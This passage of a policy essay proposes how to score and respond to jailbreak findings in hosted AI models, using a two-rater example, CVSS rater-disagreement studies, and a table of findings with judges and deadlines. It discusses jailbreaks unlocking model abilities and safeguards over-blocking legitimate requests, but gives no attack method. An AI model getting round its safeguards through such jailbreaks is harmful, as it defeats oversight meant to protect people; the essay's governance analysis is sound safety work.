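| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense or special access | Anyone can look it up | 2 | 1 |
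| Total | | | 6 | 7 |

This example uses invented bands, in which a total of 1 to 3 is low, 4 to 6 medium, 7 to 9 high and 10 to 12 critical. As in Anthropic's July draft, a capability gain of zero ends the scoring. The totals differ by only one point, but the second rater's verdict is "high" and the first rater's, because of the zero, is the lowest possible. The first rater would leave the finding for routine maintenance, while the second might want to restrict the model that day.

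The two raters can find the source of their disagreement by exchanging scores one criterion at a time. If the first rater adopts the second's score for discovery, her verdict doesn't change. If she instead adopts the second's score for capability gain, her total becomes 8 and she too says "high". The whole disagreement therefore comes from capability gain.

The first rater scored what the researcher had demonstrated, which weaker models could match. The second scored what she thought the jailbreak would make possible on a harder program. A more precise description of the scores could make clear which of these to rate. If raters were meant to score what the jailbreak would make possible, they would still need to try it on harder programs.

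The two raters could learn this only because they had the separate scores. Publishing only "high" or "low" hides the most useful part of the rating, so developers should publish all four scores and name the tools they used as the baseline.

### How well raters agree on software flaws

The Forum's framework resembles the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard way to rate flaws in ordinary software. A CVSS rater makes eight choices about a flaw, such as whether an attacker can exploit it over a network and whether a user has to do something first. A formula turns these choices into a score from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 or higher count as critical. Different raters are supposed to get similar results for the same flaw.

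In *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues tested this with 196 people who use CVSS at work. Each rated four flaws from written descriptions. In one common type, an attacker plants malicious code in a web page, and it runs when somebody visits. Raters had to say whether the attack requires action by a user. Under the official guidance it does, because the victim has to visit the page, but only 58 per cent of raters chose that answer. Although they agreed about how the attack works, they disagreed about whether a visit counts as an action.

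The results were even worse for "scope", which is whether a flaw in one component lets an attacker affect others. One participant wrote that if you ask ten people, "you get 10 coin tosses". The raters split roughly 60 to 40 on all five flaws for which the researchers compared these answers.

Raters also disagreed with their own earlier answers. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the severity of two of the same flaws again, and 68 per cent of these raters changed at least one rating. Overall, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed, or about 43 per cent. The descriptions were the same both times, so they contained no new information to justify a change.

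Participants with more years of CVSS experience were no more accurate. Those who consulted the official guidance while rating did better, but about 30 per cent of participants had never read it. One participant admitted choosing an answer to lower the score to a level that seemed right. A developer could do the same when scoring a jailbreak, and would have a stronger motive.

Wunder and colleagues chose questions that experienced raters had called difficult, so their results probably exaggerate the inconsistency of CVSS as a whole. However, they summarise an earlier study in which Holm and Afridi used a mostly random selection of flaws. In that study, 38 per cent of the ratings fell in a different severity band from the one in the main American database of flaws.

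Raters may well agree less about jailbreaks than about CVSS scores. Wunder and colleagues concentrated on questions that depend little on a flaw's surroundings, because raters otherwise complain that they lack information. Capability gain depends almost entirely on the surroundings, since the rater has to know what every other available tool can do at the time. CVSS also comes with official worked examples, so researchers can often tell which answer is correct, but they have no such reference for a new kind of jailbreak.

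Most participants still found CVSS useful, and a jailbreak scale could be useful too because, like CVSS, it would give people the same questions to argue about. But a government shouldn't suspend a model, or leave it running, because one rater's total fell just above or below a cutoff. At least two people should rate each serious finding separately, and if they disagree about capability gain, someone should test the jailbreak on harder tasks before anyone averages their scores.

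### What to fix before the release

Anthropic predicted in its pre-release review that someone would find a narrow jailbreak in Fable 5. When Amazon found one, the government still treated it as a reason to withdraw the model. The two sides had not publicly agreed on whether such a finding should count as a reason for withdrawal. A developer can avoid some of this confusion by publishing a list like the following with its release decision. The deadlines are suggestions for a hosted model.

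| Finding | Who judges it | First step | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone is using the model in a serious attack | The developer's staff on duty, then an outside panel | Block the users and the ability involved | One hour for the block, two days for the panel |
| A jailbreak may unlock abilities that other available tools lack | Two outside raters and one from the developer | Limit those abilities to vetted users while testers try harder tasks | One day for the limit, seven days for the tests |
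| Tests show that a jailbreak adds nothing to existing tools | The developer, with an outsider checking a sample | Fix it in a routine update | 30 days |
| Testers break a safeguard much faster than the review assumed | The reviewers who made the estimate | Recalculate the risk and compare it with the limit | 14 days |
| Safeguards block more legitimate requests than the agreed share | The developer and representatives of its users | Adjust the safeguards, or exempt vetted users | 30 days |

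The last row is there because a release decision can also be too cautious. Without it, new findings could lead to tighter safeguards but never to looser ones.

Until the tests on harder tasks are finished, the highest of the three ratings should apply. Otherwise the developer could delay action by disputing the score. The temporary limit should expire after the seven days unless the outside raters publish a reason to extend it, so that a critic can't keep a model restricted by raising doubts without resolving them.

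The developer also has to be technically able to take the first step. Anthropic had to switch Fable 5 off for everybody because it couldn't tell foreign users from Americans. A developer could prepare for a similar order by building separate controls for hacking requests, unverified users and particular countries, and testing them before release. It should also keep enough records to find out whether anyone else has used a jailbreak. Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days partly for this purpose, although this reduces their privacy to some extent. On 12 June it should still have had the records of all three days since the launch.

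Anthropic is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and it takes outside findings through a programme on HackerOne, a platform where researchers report security flaws. It has also promised to start work on temporary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class. But its example of such a jailbreak is one attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. People need a deadline that applies before attacks reach that stage, and the developer shouldn't be the only one who can confirm how severe a finding is.

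If a government can order a suspension, it should use the same list. It could state in writing which finding it relies on and what result would end the suspension. If the details are secret, an outsider with security clearance could check them and say publicly whether they fit the stated reason. Anthropic says governments should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent legal process, so the company and its critics may be closer on this than they appeared in the June dispute.

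Most of these steps are useless for an open-weight model. Once the weights are public, the developer can only warn the people at risk, help them strengthen their defences, and reconsider its next release. So before publishing the weights, it should ask its reviewers how likely each of the first four findings on the list is within a year. If they think one is fairly likely, and that finding would lead the developer to withdraw a hosted model, the developer should not publish the weights.
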